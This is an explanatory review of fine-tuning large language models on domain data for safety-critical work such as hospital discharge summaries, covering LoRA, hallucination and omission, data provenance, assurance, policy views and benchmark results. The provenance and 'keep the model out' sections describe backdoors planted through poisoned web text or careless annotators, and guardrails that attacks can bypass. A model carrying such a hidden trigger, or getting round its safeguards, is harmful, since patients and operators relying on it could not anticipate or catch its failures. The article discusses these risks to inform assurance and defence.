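# Fine-Tuning Large Pre-Trained Models on Domain Data for Safety-Critical Use: Data Provenance, Hallucination and Assurance

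## How general models are adapted to a specialist field, and what assurance asks of them

Fine-tuning means training an existing machine-learning model further on a smaller, chosen set of data. Organisations use it to turn a general model into a tool for one field. The general model, called the base model or foundation model, is usually a large language model trained on a very large and varied body of text. The specialist text, images or records are the domain data, and the result is an adapted model.

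A function is safety-critical when its failure can cause death, serious injury or major damage. The aviation, nuclear and medical industries have long required evidence before software performs such a function, but they developed these requirements for programs that engineers write line by line. An adapted model learns its behaviour from data, most of which comes from outside the organisation that will rely on the model.

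### From base model to adapted model

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. In pre-training, an algorithm goes through a huge body of text, without checking whether its sentences are true, and adjusts the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) given the tokens before it.

Continued pre-training repeats this with text from one field. Supervised fine-tuning instead uses pairs of an input x and the output y that a person would want. Training raises the sum log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | x, y₁) + …, and so raises the probability of producing the wanted answer token by token. The model learns to produce answers like those in the examples, so training makes its doses match a patient's chart only to the extent that the examples teach it to copy doses faithfully.

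*A Bilingual On-Premises AI Agent for Clinical Drafting* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes how Severance Hospital in Seoul went through all of these stages. The project started with the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta (anyone can download its weights). The Korean company Saltlux had already trained it further on 1.5 terabytes of general text to improve its Korean. The project team then trained it on 90 gigabytes of medical text and 9 of general text, and finally on 300 input-output pairs for each type of document, with physicians preparing the desired outputs. The hospital's own contribution was by far the smallest in volume, but it determined what the drafts look like.

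Updating every weight is expensive, so many developers use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced. A model's weights sit in large matrices. LoRA leaves a weight matrix W₀ as it is and learns a correction to it, written as the product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + BA

W₀ has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where r (the rank) is small. In GPT-3, which Hu and colleagues used as their large test case, d and k are both 12,288 for these matrices, so each W₀ holds 12,288 × 12,288 = 150,994,944 weights. With r = 4, B and A together hold 4 × (12,288 + 12,288) = 98,304, which is 1,536 times fewer. Hu and colleagues adapted only some of the matrices, so the reduction over the whole model was larger still. The file to store for each new task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

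B starts at zero, so the model is identical to its base when training begins. W₀ stays frozen throughout, but LoRA does alter the model. For use, the developer normally adds BA into W₀ and runs the sum, a step that *BaLoRA* (2026) still describes as the usual one. A small correction can also have a large effect. Tanwar, Nathani and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs*, compared medical models with their bases and found the weights very similar. Yet when they removed the directions of change that fine-tuning had added to one Llama-based model, its average accuracy on ten medical test sets fell from 72% to 25%. For two models from other families, the same operation lowered accuracy by six points and by less than one, so the importance of the correction varies greatly between models.

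Fine-tuning is now cheap enough for a hospital to do. In *Large Language Model-Based Generation of Discharge Summaries*, Rodrigues and Lopes (2025) fine-tuned two models with 7 billion weights each on the notes from 20,357 hospital admissions. They used a single graphics card and QLoRA, a memory-saving fine-tuning method, and each run took under four days. They could not do the same with GPT-4 or Gemini because those models' weights are not public.

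Retrieval leaves the model's weights unchanged, unlike continued pre-training, supervised fine-tuning and LoRA. A separate program fetches relevant documents when the question arrives and adds them to the model's input. Prompting also changes only the input, for instance by adding worked examples. Burn, Zwick and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Responsible and Privacy-Preserving Generation of Inpatient Clinical Discharge Notes*, tried four such examples at a Swiss hospital as an alternative to fine-tuning.

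The distinction affects what evidence is needed. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the British safety consultancy wrote for the UK's nuclear regulator, advises that any change to the training inputs will probably require complete revalidation of the trained model. On that view, the base model's earlier test results cannot be assumed to hold after fine-tuning.

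### A hospital and three hazards

A recurring example is a hospital that fine-tunes an open-weight model on its own past records and uses it to draft discharge summaries with medication lists. A doctor edits and signs each draft, and the patient's family doctor then acts on it.

This is close to current practice. The Seoul system has been in routine use since November 2024. In a Dutch academic hospital, Nadalini et al. (2026) followed 25 clinicians who generated 379 drafts in nine weeks with a language model built into the records system. The researchers could trace the model's text in 29% of the final letters.

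In safety engineering, a hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm. The hospital faces at least three hazards: the summary lists a drug the patient never received, gives the wrong dose of a real one, or leaves out an allergy. *CuraView* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for finding errors in discharge summaries, gives an example of a wrong dose in which 81 mg of aspirin in the record becomes 325 mg in the summary. These hazards injure someone only if a person relies on the summary when prescribing, dispensing or taking a drug.

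### Hallucination and omission

A hallucination is a plausible statement by a model that is false or unsupported by its source. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) divides hallucinations into intrinsic ones, which contradict the source, and extrinsic ones, which the source can neither confirm nor refute. If a news article reports that US regulators approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, a summary that dates the approval to 2021 contains an intrinsic hallucination. An added remark about Chinese trials of a COVID-19 vaccine would be extrinsic, though it may well be true.

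The wrong dose is intrinsic because the chart shows a different number. The invented drug is usually extrinsic. Ye and colleagues use this distinction to grade each sentence. A sentence that conflicts with the patient's record gets the worst grade, E4. A sentence that doesn't conflict gets E3 if it has too little support, E2 if its support is indirect, and E1 if its support is explicit. In their example of E2, a summary states that a patient has diabetes when the record shows no such diagnosis but does show long-term use of metformin, a diabetes drug. A doctor might draw the same inference, but it could be wrong because metformin has other uses.

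Whether a claim is false depends on the source it is checked against. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, propose that every evaluation should name its reference, the part of it that the model could see, and a rule for settling conflicts between sources. Each claim is then true, false or unknown, and an output counts as a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false. The hospital must therefore decide whether to treat its record as complete. If it does, a drug that appears in the draft but not in the record is a false entry. If it accepts that patients also take drugs from other clinics or from the supermarket, the same entry is unknown, and so not a hallucination under this definition. Two hospitals that decide differently could report different hallucination rates for identical drafts.

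The missing allergy is an omission. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, a study of models that write discharge instructions, defines omission as the absence of clinically salient information that was in the reference text and is needed for safe care. Usage is not settled on whether omission counts as hallucination. *HAD* (2025) lists it as a kind of hallucination, and *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) does so in part.

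There are good reasons to separate omissions from false statements. Checking a summary sentence by sentence can catch a wrong dose but not a missing allergy, because there is no sentence to check. The two also occur at different rates. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, Song, Park and colleagues (2025) audited 50 drafts from the Seoul system and found six omissions and one invention, a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Six physicians had written notes by hand on the same cases, and in 21 of the 36 relevant notes they had left out the same items as the model. Song and colleagues conclude that most of the missing items were of low importance, which is a judgement about salience that can't be made from the text alone. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (2026), a Dutch comparison of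 292 pairs of summaries, similarly reports that clinicians rated the model's versions less complete than the physicians' but about equally correct.

### Provenance

Provenance is the record of where data or a model came from, who changed it and how. An adapted model needs this record for its base data, its fine-tuning data and its weights.

The base model's training data is the hardest for a hospital to account for, because other people collected it. Adelard notes that pre-trained models often lack provenance for their code or training data, so they may contain backdoors, which are faulty behaviours, planted or accidental, that appear only under particular conditions. In Seoul, the model passed from Meta through Saltlux to a project team that trained its medical model outside the hospital. Only the last step, which used patient data, took place inside.

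Even that last step needs careful documentation. Kim and colleagues report 300 pairs per document type. Song and colleagues, writing about the same project's emergency-department tool, report that two physicians chose 592 of 2,028 cases for this training. The papers may describe different versions. A provenance record would show which set produced the current weights.

A merged LoRA model's weights look like any other file of numbers. Only someone who kept the matrices B and A can recover the base weights, by subtracting their product. The record of how the model was made therefore has to exist outside the file, and Adelard wants it to cover the training and test data, the training process and the final model. Even the order of the training examples can change the result significantly.

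### How engineers reach confidence in software

Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For conventional software, engineers build this confidence from a specification. One requirement might be that prescribing software must reject any order for more than 4 grams of paracetamol a day. Traceability means that engineers can follow this requirement through the design to the lines of code that add up the doses, and then to the tests that run those lines at 3.9, 4.0 and 4.1 grams. The program behaves predictably between such boundary values, so a few tests cover a wide range of inputs. Engineers distinguish verification, which checks the system against its specification, from validation, which checks that it meets users' needs in operation (Huang, Ruan and colleagues, 2023, *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models*).

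Hazard analysis begins with a list of the system's dangerous states. Engineers work out which component failures could produce each one and add protection where it is missing. The severity of the harm then sets a target, such as a maximum probability of failure each time the function runs.

The number of tests needed depends on the target failure rate. If the probability of failure is p, the chance that n independent, representative tests all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that p is below one in a thousand, n must be large enough that this chance would be at most 0.05 if p were one in a thousand, which takes about 3,000 tests without a failure. Before deployment, two physicians in Seoul graded 100 drafts of each document type for quality. If they had instead counted dangerous errors and found none, 100 drafts would have supported a claim, at the same confidence, that fewer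 than about 3% of drafts of that type contain one.

Adelard's report sets out how a learned model breaks this process at nearly every step. The developer can ask for "an accurate summary" but cannot specify the right output for every possible chart. If that were possible, ordinary software would probably do the job. In Adelard's words, "the training data therefore provides the specification of the AI system", including any gaps and mistakes in that data. Traceability is also lost, because no particular weight implements the rule about allergies. When the model omits an allergy, the engineer has no faulty line to repair, and retraining to fix the omission also changes the model's behaviour on every other chart. Hazard analysis can still list the dangerous states, but it cannot identify the inputs that will produce them. Testing provides weaker evidence, because good behaviour on two similar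 charts does not guarantee good behaviour on one that lies between them. A person usually has to read each output to judge it, so 3,000 tests take a lot of work.

Another difficulty, which Huang and colleagues stress, is that a language model can give different outputs for the same input. This one is easier to address. Burn and colleagues remove most of the variation by setting their models to always pick the most probable next token. This makes errors repeatable and so easier to investigate, but it does not help predict new ones.

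Adelard, a consultancy, concludes that an AI component cannot at present be as reliable as conventional software, and that the obstacles are effectively insurmountable with current technology for all but the simplest applications. This is expert judgement about a class of systems rather than a measurement of any one model, and Adelard does not treat it as grounds for a ban. British nuclear operators must reduce risk as low as is reasonably practicable, and a fallible component may meet that requirement if it removes more risk than it adds. The argument for using it must then rest on the whole system, including the people who read the output, any monitor that can block it, and a safety case that brings the evidence together.

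## Four views on using adapted models where errors can cause serious harm

Adelard would base the case for using a learned component on the whole system around it. Some people who work on the problem would focus on the training data instead. Others would examine the finished model much as a medical board examines a doctor, and still others would keep such models away from dangerous functions for now. Few people hold any of these views in a pure form, but each would lead a hospital to do something different when deciding whether to approve its discharge-summary tool.

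### Specialise and curate

One view is that a model will be wrong where its training text is wrong or sparse, and that the remedy is better text. Feng, Meng and colleagues (2025), who trained a language model at China Mobile, make this argument in full in *JT-Safe*. They trace hallucination to the base model's pre-training. A model that learns to predict the next token absorbs the errors and biases in its data along with the knowledge, and it has to guess where the data are sparse. They take an example from OpenAI researchers: if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the model's uncertainty about any given person's birthday will be about 20%. Later training removes some of these faults, but it also encourages confident answers to questions beyond the model's knowledge.

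Feng and colleagues conclude that such problems "cannot be avoided merely through peripheral controls", like retrieval and separate safety filters, though they accept that these measures help. Their remedy is to attach context to each training document, including its date, author, source and safety risks, so that the model can learn to give a journal article more weight than a preprint. Similarly, a model trained on dated dosing guidelines could learn to prefer the current one. They also added text about industry and medical care, which they think ordinary web data under-represent.

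Feng and colleagues blame both the data and the next-token objective for hallucination, but their remedy changes only the data. They also concede that no amount of cleaning can remove every error from so large a dataset. Their reasoning therefore supports better data as an improvement, but it doesn't show that a model trained this way is safe enough for any particular use. Their average gain over a comparable model was also modest, at 1.79%.

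A hospital cannot redo pre-training on 1.5 trillion tokens, as China Mobile did, so it can only choose its base model and curate its own much smaller dataset. *Document Retrieval Augmented Fine-Tuning (DRAFT) for safety-critical software assessments* (Bolton, Sheikhfathollahi and colleagues, 2025) describes work on that smaller scale. The team's tool retrieves passages from a supplier's documents and from the software safety standard to help railway assessors judge whether the supplier has followed the standard. In earlier work, the team's model had sometimes mistaken the standard for the supplier's evidence, and had invented reasons why irrelevant passages mattered. The curators' best argument against relying on retrieval alone is that better retrieval would have solved only part of this, because the model was also misusing the passages it received. Bolton and colleagues therefore fine-tuned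 it on examples with irrelevant passages mixed in.

Much then depends on how carefully people vet the examples. In DRAFT, another language model wrote the training answers. Professional assessors checked about a tenth of them, changing roughly 30% of that sample and making major changes to about 5%. The team considered that rate low enough to leave the rest unchecked. If the sample was representative, around 150 of the 3,000 or so unchecked answers had serious faults. A hospital would also be tempted to check only a sample, since few doctors would agree to reread 20,000 old summaries. Bolton and colleagues measured a 7% improvement but doubt that fine-tuning always justifies its cost for organisations that can use a state-of-the-art model.

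A hospital that took this view would have pharmacists correct the medication lists in its old summaries, discard the summaries they could not correct, and train the model on the rest.

### Judge the finished system

Some health-policy scholars want to oversee clinical AI in a similar way to physicians. Nobody can inspect a physician's brain for faulty knowledge of drug doses, so medical boards set examinations, senior doctors supervise junior ones, and hospitals watch for poor results. These scholars reason that if nobody can judge a model's competence from its weights or training data, it is sensible to observe it at work. They want to observe the product that patients and doctors will use, because the same base model can behave well with one set of instructions and records and badly with another.

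In *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (2025), Bressman, Shachar and Stern asked whether it was time to license AI. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, had by then cleared more than 1,000 AI tools, mostly for narrow tasks. Generative products fit this system badly. As Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, explains, one company may build the foundation model, another may fine-tune it, and others may add plug-ins, with no clear regulatory accountability. The same is broadly true of most adapted models.

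Bergman, whom Penn LDI interviewed alongside Bressman, gives the example of an AI system that provides primary care at a rural clinic with few or no physicians left. It would first have to at least match the median recent human candidate on all three steps of the US medical licensing examination. It would then work under supervision at the clinic, like a doctor in residency.

The FDA explored a related idea in an August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which it does not present as policy. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes a passage in which the agency considers evaluating "the final user-facing device" rather than the foundation model alone. Some supporters of licensing disagree. CHLPI, a health-law centre at Harvard, has publicised a proposal by four policy experts to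 license the base model and specify its scope of practice. If Adelard is right that a change in training inputs calls for complete revalidation, a licence for the base model would be poor evidence about the version the hospital had fine-tuned.

Industry broadly supports the FDA's direction. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), which draws on the views of device makers and model providers, supports judging risk by how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. The Chamber adds that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools. Sharif Vakili, whose company UpDoc uses AI to follow up with patients between visits, praised the FDA's paper to the trade publication MedTech Dive. Elad Walach of the imaging company Aidoc was less enthusiastic, calling specific guidance helpful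 but not critical.

The FDA is considering accepting more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards, which would benefit these companies. Monitoring also has support outside industry. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that current standards are too loose and that vendors do not always keep their products working well.

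The weak point is the comparison with doctors. An examination samples a tiny part of medicine, and it works because human abilities tend to go together: a candidate who can explain how aspirin affects clotting can nearly always copy "81 mg" from a chart. Nobody has established that this holds for a language model. Supervised practice would test the copying directly, but a few hundred supervised summaries would probably miss an error that occurs once in ten thousand. It is also unclear how to set the pass mark. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, objects that the FDA has not discussed how developers should write design requirements for a device whose outputs vary, although acceptance criteria ought to follow from those requirements. The approach also has no track record in US device regulation. When MedTech Dive reported on the paper, the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices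 with an AI component, but none that used generative AI.

### Guard the model

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) write in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that engineers of aircraft, nuclear plants and other critical systems typically have to show that a system fails less than once in a billion demands. By the arithmetic used earlier for one failure in a thousand, tests alone would need about three billion successful runs to support such a claim, so engineers also rely on a near-complete understanding of how the system works. Bloomfield and Rushby consider that understanding infeasible for a learned model because its inner workings are opaque. They propose trusting the learned part as little as possible and surrounding it with simpler parts that engineers can assure.

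The reasoning depends on three terms that engineers distinguish. A fault is a defect in the system, such as whatever in the fine-tuned weights makes the model misreport aspirin doses. An error is the resulting wrong value, here 325 mg in the draft where the chart has 81 mg. A failure occurs when the system as a whole misbehaves, in this case when the wrong dose reaches the family doctor. Fault avoidance aims to build a system without defects, while fault tolerance accepts that there will be defects and stops errors before they become failures. The hospital could do this with a short conventional program that compares every dose in the draft with the pharmacy record and blocks the draft if they differ. If a failure still occurs, good design can make it safe, as when a faulty train stops, and can help people recover from it.

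Bloomfield and Rushby call this the dependability perspective. They contrast it with a trustworthiness perspective, whose followers seek assurance for the learned part itself through careful training, fine-tuning, internal guardrails and automated examination. The two are ends of a spectrum, and a project's place on it depends on how much its safety argument relies on the model behaving well. For the discharge summaries, a purely dependability-based argument would have to hold even if the model wrote doses at random, while a purely trustworthiness-based one would have to hold with no dose check. Most projects will fall between the two. Bloomfield and Rushby see merit in both approaches when done well, but they object that work on trustworthiness often fails to assess realistically what harm could occur and how confident people need to be that it will be prevented.

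Specialising and curating belongs towards the trustworthiness end. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024), the engineers Bloomfield and Rushby criticise company and government safety frameworks for advanced AI because those frameworks mitigate risk by adjusting the model, for instance by fine-tuning, which "resembles the fox guarding the henhouse". They were not writing about hospitals, but the same criticism applies there. If a hospital retrains its model to stop it inventing drugs, the patient's only protection against the next invented drug is that same model.

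They have more in common with those who would judge the finished system. They too treat safety as a property of a system in its setting, and they note that the US aviation regulator certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers but never software on its own. The two groups disagree about evidence, because a competence examination is still a test, and Bloomfield and Rushby consider testing alone sufficient only for everyday risks.

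Guarding has an advantage for any organisation that adapts somebody else's model, because the safety argument can hold even if the organisation doesn't know the model's origins. Bloomfield and Rushby compare this to how engineers learned to use bought-in programs, or "Software Of Uncertain Pedigree", inside critical products. But a guard must be able to recognise an error. In a self-driving car it has to detect other vehicles, which itself takes machine learning, so Bloomfield and Rushby accept that such systems need both perspectives. In a discharge summary, a guard can check some of the content, by comparing each dose with the pharmacy record and using the allergy list to find omissions. No simple program can decide whether "kidney function recovered well" fairly describes a week of blood tests.

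### Keep the model out for now

Even when a competent team builds a guard, the system still contains an unexamined component. Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) argue in *Mind the Gap* that this is enough to disqualify commercial foundation models from military use. Khlaaf and West work at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, and Whittaker works at the messaging service Signal. They start from traceability, which they use broadly to mean a record of everything that goes into a system. Military and safety-critical engineering requires this record so that a buyer can be sure nobody has tampered with the product.

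Khlaaf and colleagues argue that commercial models cannot meet this requirement because much of their training text comes from the open web, where an attacker can plant material. Unknown workers also write, select and score examples, and any of them could introduce a backdoor, deliberately or through carelessness. Adding safeguards afterwards does not solve the problem, since attacks transfer from one model to another and "any fine-tuning or guardrails" could be bypassed. They conclude that it "may be necessary" to insulate military AI systems from commercial foundation models. They do not consider a purpose-built military model a full solution either. Its origin would be known, but it would remain inaccurate, and an adversary could still extract its training data by studying its outputs. The risk of data extraction applies equally to a hospital model trained on patient records.

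How far the rest of the argument applies outside the military depends on who might attack the system. Hostile states have strong reasons to study a targeting system and craft inputs that mislead it. Attackers put less effort into misleading a drafting tool on a hospital's internal network, although poisoned web text would reach both systems through the base model.

In *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, a position paper presented at a leading machine-learning conference in 2025, Cummings reaches a similar conclusion because of hallucination rather than provenance. Weapon control demands judgement when information is missing or false, and a model that invents facts adds to the uncertainty. Cummings argues that human supervision is a poor remedy because overloaded operators under time pressure tend to follow a machine's recommendation without question (automation bias).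 Cummings therefore wants a moratorium until researchers can reliably predict hallucinations and developers have physical ranges for testing. The paper extends this call to every safety-critical system, including those that cause injury or death only indirectly. That would include a model that drafts discharge summaries, where a wrong dose could harm a patient.

Some of the paper's evidence is dated. It cites hallucination rates of 28.6% in scientific writing and 58% in legal analysis, both for versions of GPT-4, which newer models far outperform. Better models weaken the claim that hallucinations are frequent, but they do not by themselves satisfy Cummings's condition. A model that errs in only one summary in a thousand still fails it if nobody can predict which kinds of chart will cause the error.

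The paper's best evidence on this point comes from self-driving cars. In US crash reports, cars that braked for objects that did not exist caused about twice as many accidents as cars that missed real ones, and engineers still disagree about when and why this happens. Cummings also notes that the US military spent 30 years developing modern drones before it deployed the Predator in 1995, while generative AI went to market without any such period of military testing.

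The argument is weaker when extended from weapons to all safety-critical systems. Much of it depends on speed and the confusion of battle, whereas a doctor editing a discharge summary has the chart at hand and usually more than a few seconds. Cummings also sets out a serious objection to any ban, which is that such systems mature only through exposure to the real world. Nobody knew how common false braking was until the cars were on the streets. The test ranges are meant to address this objection. A hospital could do something similar by running its model on real charts for months without letting any draft leave the test team.

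People who share these worries disagree about how strict the limits should be. In *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (2026), the Geneva Centre for Security Policy calls generative AI highly unsuitable for weapons but prefers strict governance and testing to an outright ban on AI-enabled weapons in general. Adelard likewise does not call for a ban in nuclear power. Khlaaf has since taken a stricter position, arguing that debates about human oversight of AI targeting distract from the technology's inaccuracy.

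### Where the views part

Some of the disagreement is about facts that experiments could settle, and some is about how much risk people should accept and who should decide.

1. Does training on domain data make answers more accurate? Large and repeatable gains would support specialising and curating. If a good general model with retrieval does as well, that view loses its main premise, while judging the finished system loses nothing, because its supporters do not mind how a product becomes accurate.

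2. Do a model's safeguards survive fine-tuning? If they do, evidence about the base model keeps some of its value, and licensing base models makes more sense. If ordinary domain training weakens them, the case grows for retesting every adapted model and for guards that sit outside the weights.

3. Can anyone establish where the training data came from, and how much damage does faulty data do? If a small amount of bad text can plant a lasting fault that nobody can find, Khlaaf and colleagues have a strong case for exclusion. If developers can trace and filter their data well enough, curation becomes more credible. Guarding is the least exposed to the answer, provided that the guard does not depend on the same data.

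4. Why do models state falsehoods, and can anyone predict when? A cause that lies mainly in the data would favour the curators. If falsehoods are permanent but follow a pattern, engineers can build guards for the known weak spots, and the condition that Cummings sets is within reach. Permanent and patternless falsehoods would favour exclusion wherever a guard cannot recognise them.

5. How much harm follows from a given error rate, and how much is tolerable? If most errors are trivial or a doctor catches them, testing the finished system and monitoring it may be enough. If a rare error can kill, the required failure rate may be lower than any affordable test could confirm, which favours guards or exclusion. What counts as tolerable is a question of values. A hospital that asks only whether the tool does better than its own tired doctors sets an easier standard than an aircraft maker that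 allows one failure in a billion. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) objects that AI laboratories and safety organisations have taken over such decisions, and calls for democratic deliberation on acceptable levels of harm to human life.

6. Can a check catch the errors before anyone relies on the output? Guarding depends on a yes. If checks miss the same errors as the model, or produce so many false alarms that doctors ignore them, Cummings's doubts about human supervision gain force in medicine too.

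7. Can the separate pieces of evidence add up to a convincing safety case? If they can do so only when the case takes little credit for the model, Bloomfield and Rushby are right about where to spend the effort. If test results and monitoring can carry most of the weight, a hospital could manage with simpler guards. If no combination is convincing, the model should stay out of the function.

8. Who should have to prove what, and who answers for the result? Provider groups have told the FDA that developers should be responsible, because they are best equipped to evaluate their tools, as Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports. A hospital that fine-tunes its own model is partly a developer itself. Anyone who thinks that the developer must prove safety before the first patient is affected will lean towards guards or exclusion.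 Those who count delay as a harm to patients, as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce does, will be readier to accept a tested product and watch it closely in use.

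## Whether training on domain data makes answers more accurate

Published results disagree about whether training a model on more medical text reduces its medical mistakes, as the case for specialising assumes. Much of the disagreement comes from which models were compared. A fair test needs two models that started from the same weights and differ only in domain training, but few comparisons meet these conditions.

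### Where domain training helped

In the DRAFT project on railway software, Bolton and colleagues measured a 7% improvement by comparing their model before and after fine-tuning. The model learned to handle documents better, but it did not need to memorise facts about railways because the retrieved passages supplied them.

Tanwar and colleagues removed the learned corrections from three medical models. Subtracting a correction should restore the starting model, so the experiment also compares each medical model with one of the same size and base. The model built on Qwen 2.5 scored about six points higher on average with its correction than without it, and gained between 6.0 and 7.4 points on three sets of exam questions.

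The model built on Llama 3 gained 47 points, but most of that gain probably came from learning how to answer test questions, so it is a misleading measure of medical knowledge. The model started from a raw pre-trained model not trained to follow instructions. Without the correction, only 55% of its answers were in the format the prompt asked for, compared with more than 99% with it. On one set of four-option clinical questions it scored 10%, while random guessing would score 25%. A model can score that far below chance only if many of its replies don't count as answers.

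The third model, a medical version of Phi-3.5, supports this reading. Its developers started from a version that already followed instructions, and its average rose by only half a point. On MedQA, a set of licensing-exam questions, it scored 59.2%, below its base model's 62.0%. The half-point gain also means little. Scores on the genetics test are all multiples of one eleventh, which suggests that the test had 11 questions. If so, a single answer on that test changes the ten-test average by 0.9 points, which is more than the entire gain.

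### Where general models did better

*Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) reports the most striking result against specialised models. It tests seven general models and four medical ones on seven tasks, which include noticing that none of the offered answers is right or that the question is nonsense, and giving the title or web link of a biomedical article. The median general model gave 76.6% of its answers without hallucination, compared with 51.3% for the median medical model. The paper's rank statistic implies that a general model scored higher than a medical one in 27 of the 28 possible pairings, so the gap does not come from one unusually good or bad model.

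However, the general and medical models were not matched. The general models included Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 87.6% without any special prompting. The medical ones included MedGemma, a much smaller open-weight model, and 13-billion-parameter models derived from early Llama models. This result can help a hospital choose between a leading general model and an existing medical one. It is much less useful for deciding whether to fine-tune, because it does not show how each medical model compares with its own base model.

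The paper concludes more broadly that safety comes from reasoning ability and wide knowledge acquired in pre-training rather than from "narrow optimization". The group comparison cannot establish this, but two other findings lend it some support. Physicians who audited the remaining hallucinations attributed 64–72% of them to faulty reasoning about causes or the order of events rather than to missing knowledge. Prompting the models to reason step by step also reduced hallucinations in 86% of the comparisons. If most errors come from faulty reasoning, training on more medical text would address the smaller share of them.

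Cao and Peng (2026), in *Benchmarking VLM Medical Hallucination across 5 Modalities*, matched models by size. They asked ten models that accept images 1,000 questions about scans, heart traces and tissue slides. A quarter of the questions were straightforward, and another quarter contained a false premise, such as asking how large a tumour is when the image shows none. The other half either came with the wrong type of image or openly suggested a false answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for six of the models. The number at the end of each name is the model's size in billions of weights.

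| Model | Medical training | Straightforward | False premise | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | No | 42.8 | 52.0 | 40.3 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | Yes | 22.8 | 0.0 | 7.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | No | 64.8 | 74.8 | 64.2 |
| MedGemma-4B | Yes | 51.2 | 2.4 | 27.0 |
| MedGemma-27B | Yes | 51.2 | 70.0 | 57.1 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | No | 55.6 | 20.0 | 40.0 |

In both size-matched pairs, the general model scores much higher than the medical one, and Cao and Peng write of "an illusion of progress" from medical fine-tuning. Much of this gap comes from the false-premise questions. The two MedGemma models score the same on straightforward questions but differ by 68 points on false-premise ones, so the medical knowledge that the straightforward questions measure does not explain the difference between them.

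Medical training may not be the reason medical models accept false premises either. Qwen2-VL-7B has had no medical training and still accepts four false premises in five, while its successor, at about half the size, rejects three in four. Newer and larger models seem to be better at rejecting false premises, whether or not they are specialised. MedGemma-4B and Qwen3-VL-4B also come from different companies and have different base models, so the 37-point gap between them can't be attributed to medical training alone. The LLaVA models are more closely related, but they date from 2023, and Cao and Peng match them by size without controlling for how each was trained. A hospital should still test its own tool for this weakness, since a referral letter that mentions a drug the patient stopped years ago can also introduce a false premise.

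In *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, Keng and Sun (2026) compared the instruction-tuned, 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with UltraMedical, a variant of the same size and architecture that other developers had fine-tuned on medical text. The first task was to choose the right definition of a term in a health record from five options. Llama scored 76.1% and UltraMedical 74.1%, a difference too small to tell which is better. The second task was to decide whether a term was jargon that a layperson would probably not understand. Llama scored 58.8% and UltraMedical 53.1%, where guessing would score 50%.

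In the second task, UltraMedical was wrong on 368 items that Llama got right, and all but one were ordinary words, such as "tablet" and "addiction", that it labelled as jargon. It was also more confident in its mistakes than Llama was in its own. Keng and Sun then measured how much each part of the network contributed directly to the answer. Largely the same parts mattered in both models, but a few that favour the answer "jargon" had more influence in UltraMedical. Reducing their influence raised its score to 56.1% without retraining the model's own weights. Fine-tuning seems to have strengthened existing features, though the method cannot detect changes that act indirectly, through later parts of the network.

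UltraMedical's training differed from Llama's in more than its subject matter, so a poor training recipe could explain the result as well as the medical data could. Keng and Sun tried to train a controlled version, but the resulting models were too unreliable to use.

### The same model with and without medical training

*MedMeta* (Ha, Favre and Portet, 2026) also varies whether the model is given the relevant documents, which matters for hospital use. The study compared the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma with MedGemma, a medical derivative with the same architecture. The models wrote conclusions for 81 published meta-analyses, which are studies that pool the results of earlier studies. Three other language models scored each conclusion from 0 to 5 against the original, and human raters with backgrounds in pharmacy, biology or health science scored a sample of 20.

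When the models received only the title and had to reason from memory, MedGemma averaged 2.17 and Gemma 1.77, a statistically significant difference of 0.40 (p = 0.004). With the abstracts of all the studies that the original had pooled, MedGemma averaged 2.72 and Gemma 2.58, and the difference of 0.14 was not significant.

The abstracts helped both models more than medical training did. Ordinary Gemma with the abstracts beat MedGemma without them by 0.4 points. Ha and colleagues conclude that improving retrieval is more promising than specialising models. *MedHallu* (2025) reports a similar finding on detecting hallucinated medical answers, where general models could outperform medically fine-tuned ones once they had the relevant knowledge.

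The evidence that documents cancel the advantage of medical training is weaker than the evidence that documents help. The 0.14-point difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.054). The human raters found no significant difference in either condition, but they rated only 20 conclusions, too few to detect anything but a large difference. Without documents, they rated MedGemma 0.43 points higher, a slightly larger lead than the automatic judges gave it. The abstracts were also a perfect set, which no real search delivers. MedGemma led by 0.31 points when a search engine retrieved five documents per query from a mostly irrelevant collection, and by 0.15 points when it retrieved ten. Medical training may therefore still help a model cope with imperfect retrieval, although Ha and colleagues' significance tests do not cover those two settings.

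Training on domain data did not help the model detect bad evidence. Ha and colleagues reversed the factual claims in every abstract, and both models wrote fluent conclusions from the reversed claims and scored about 1. A discharge-summary model with the same weakness would copy an incorrect chart entry into the draft.

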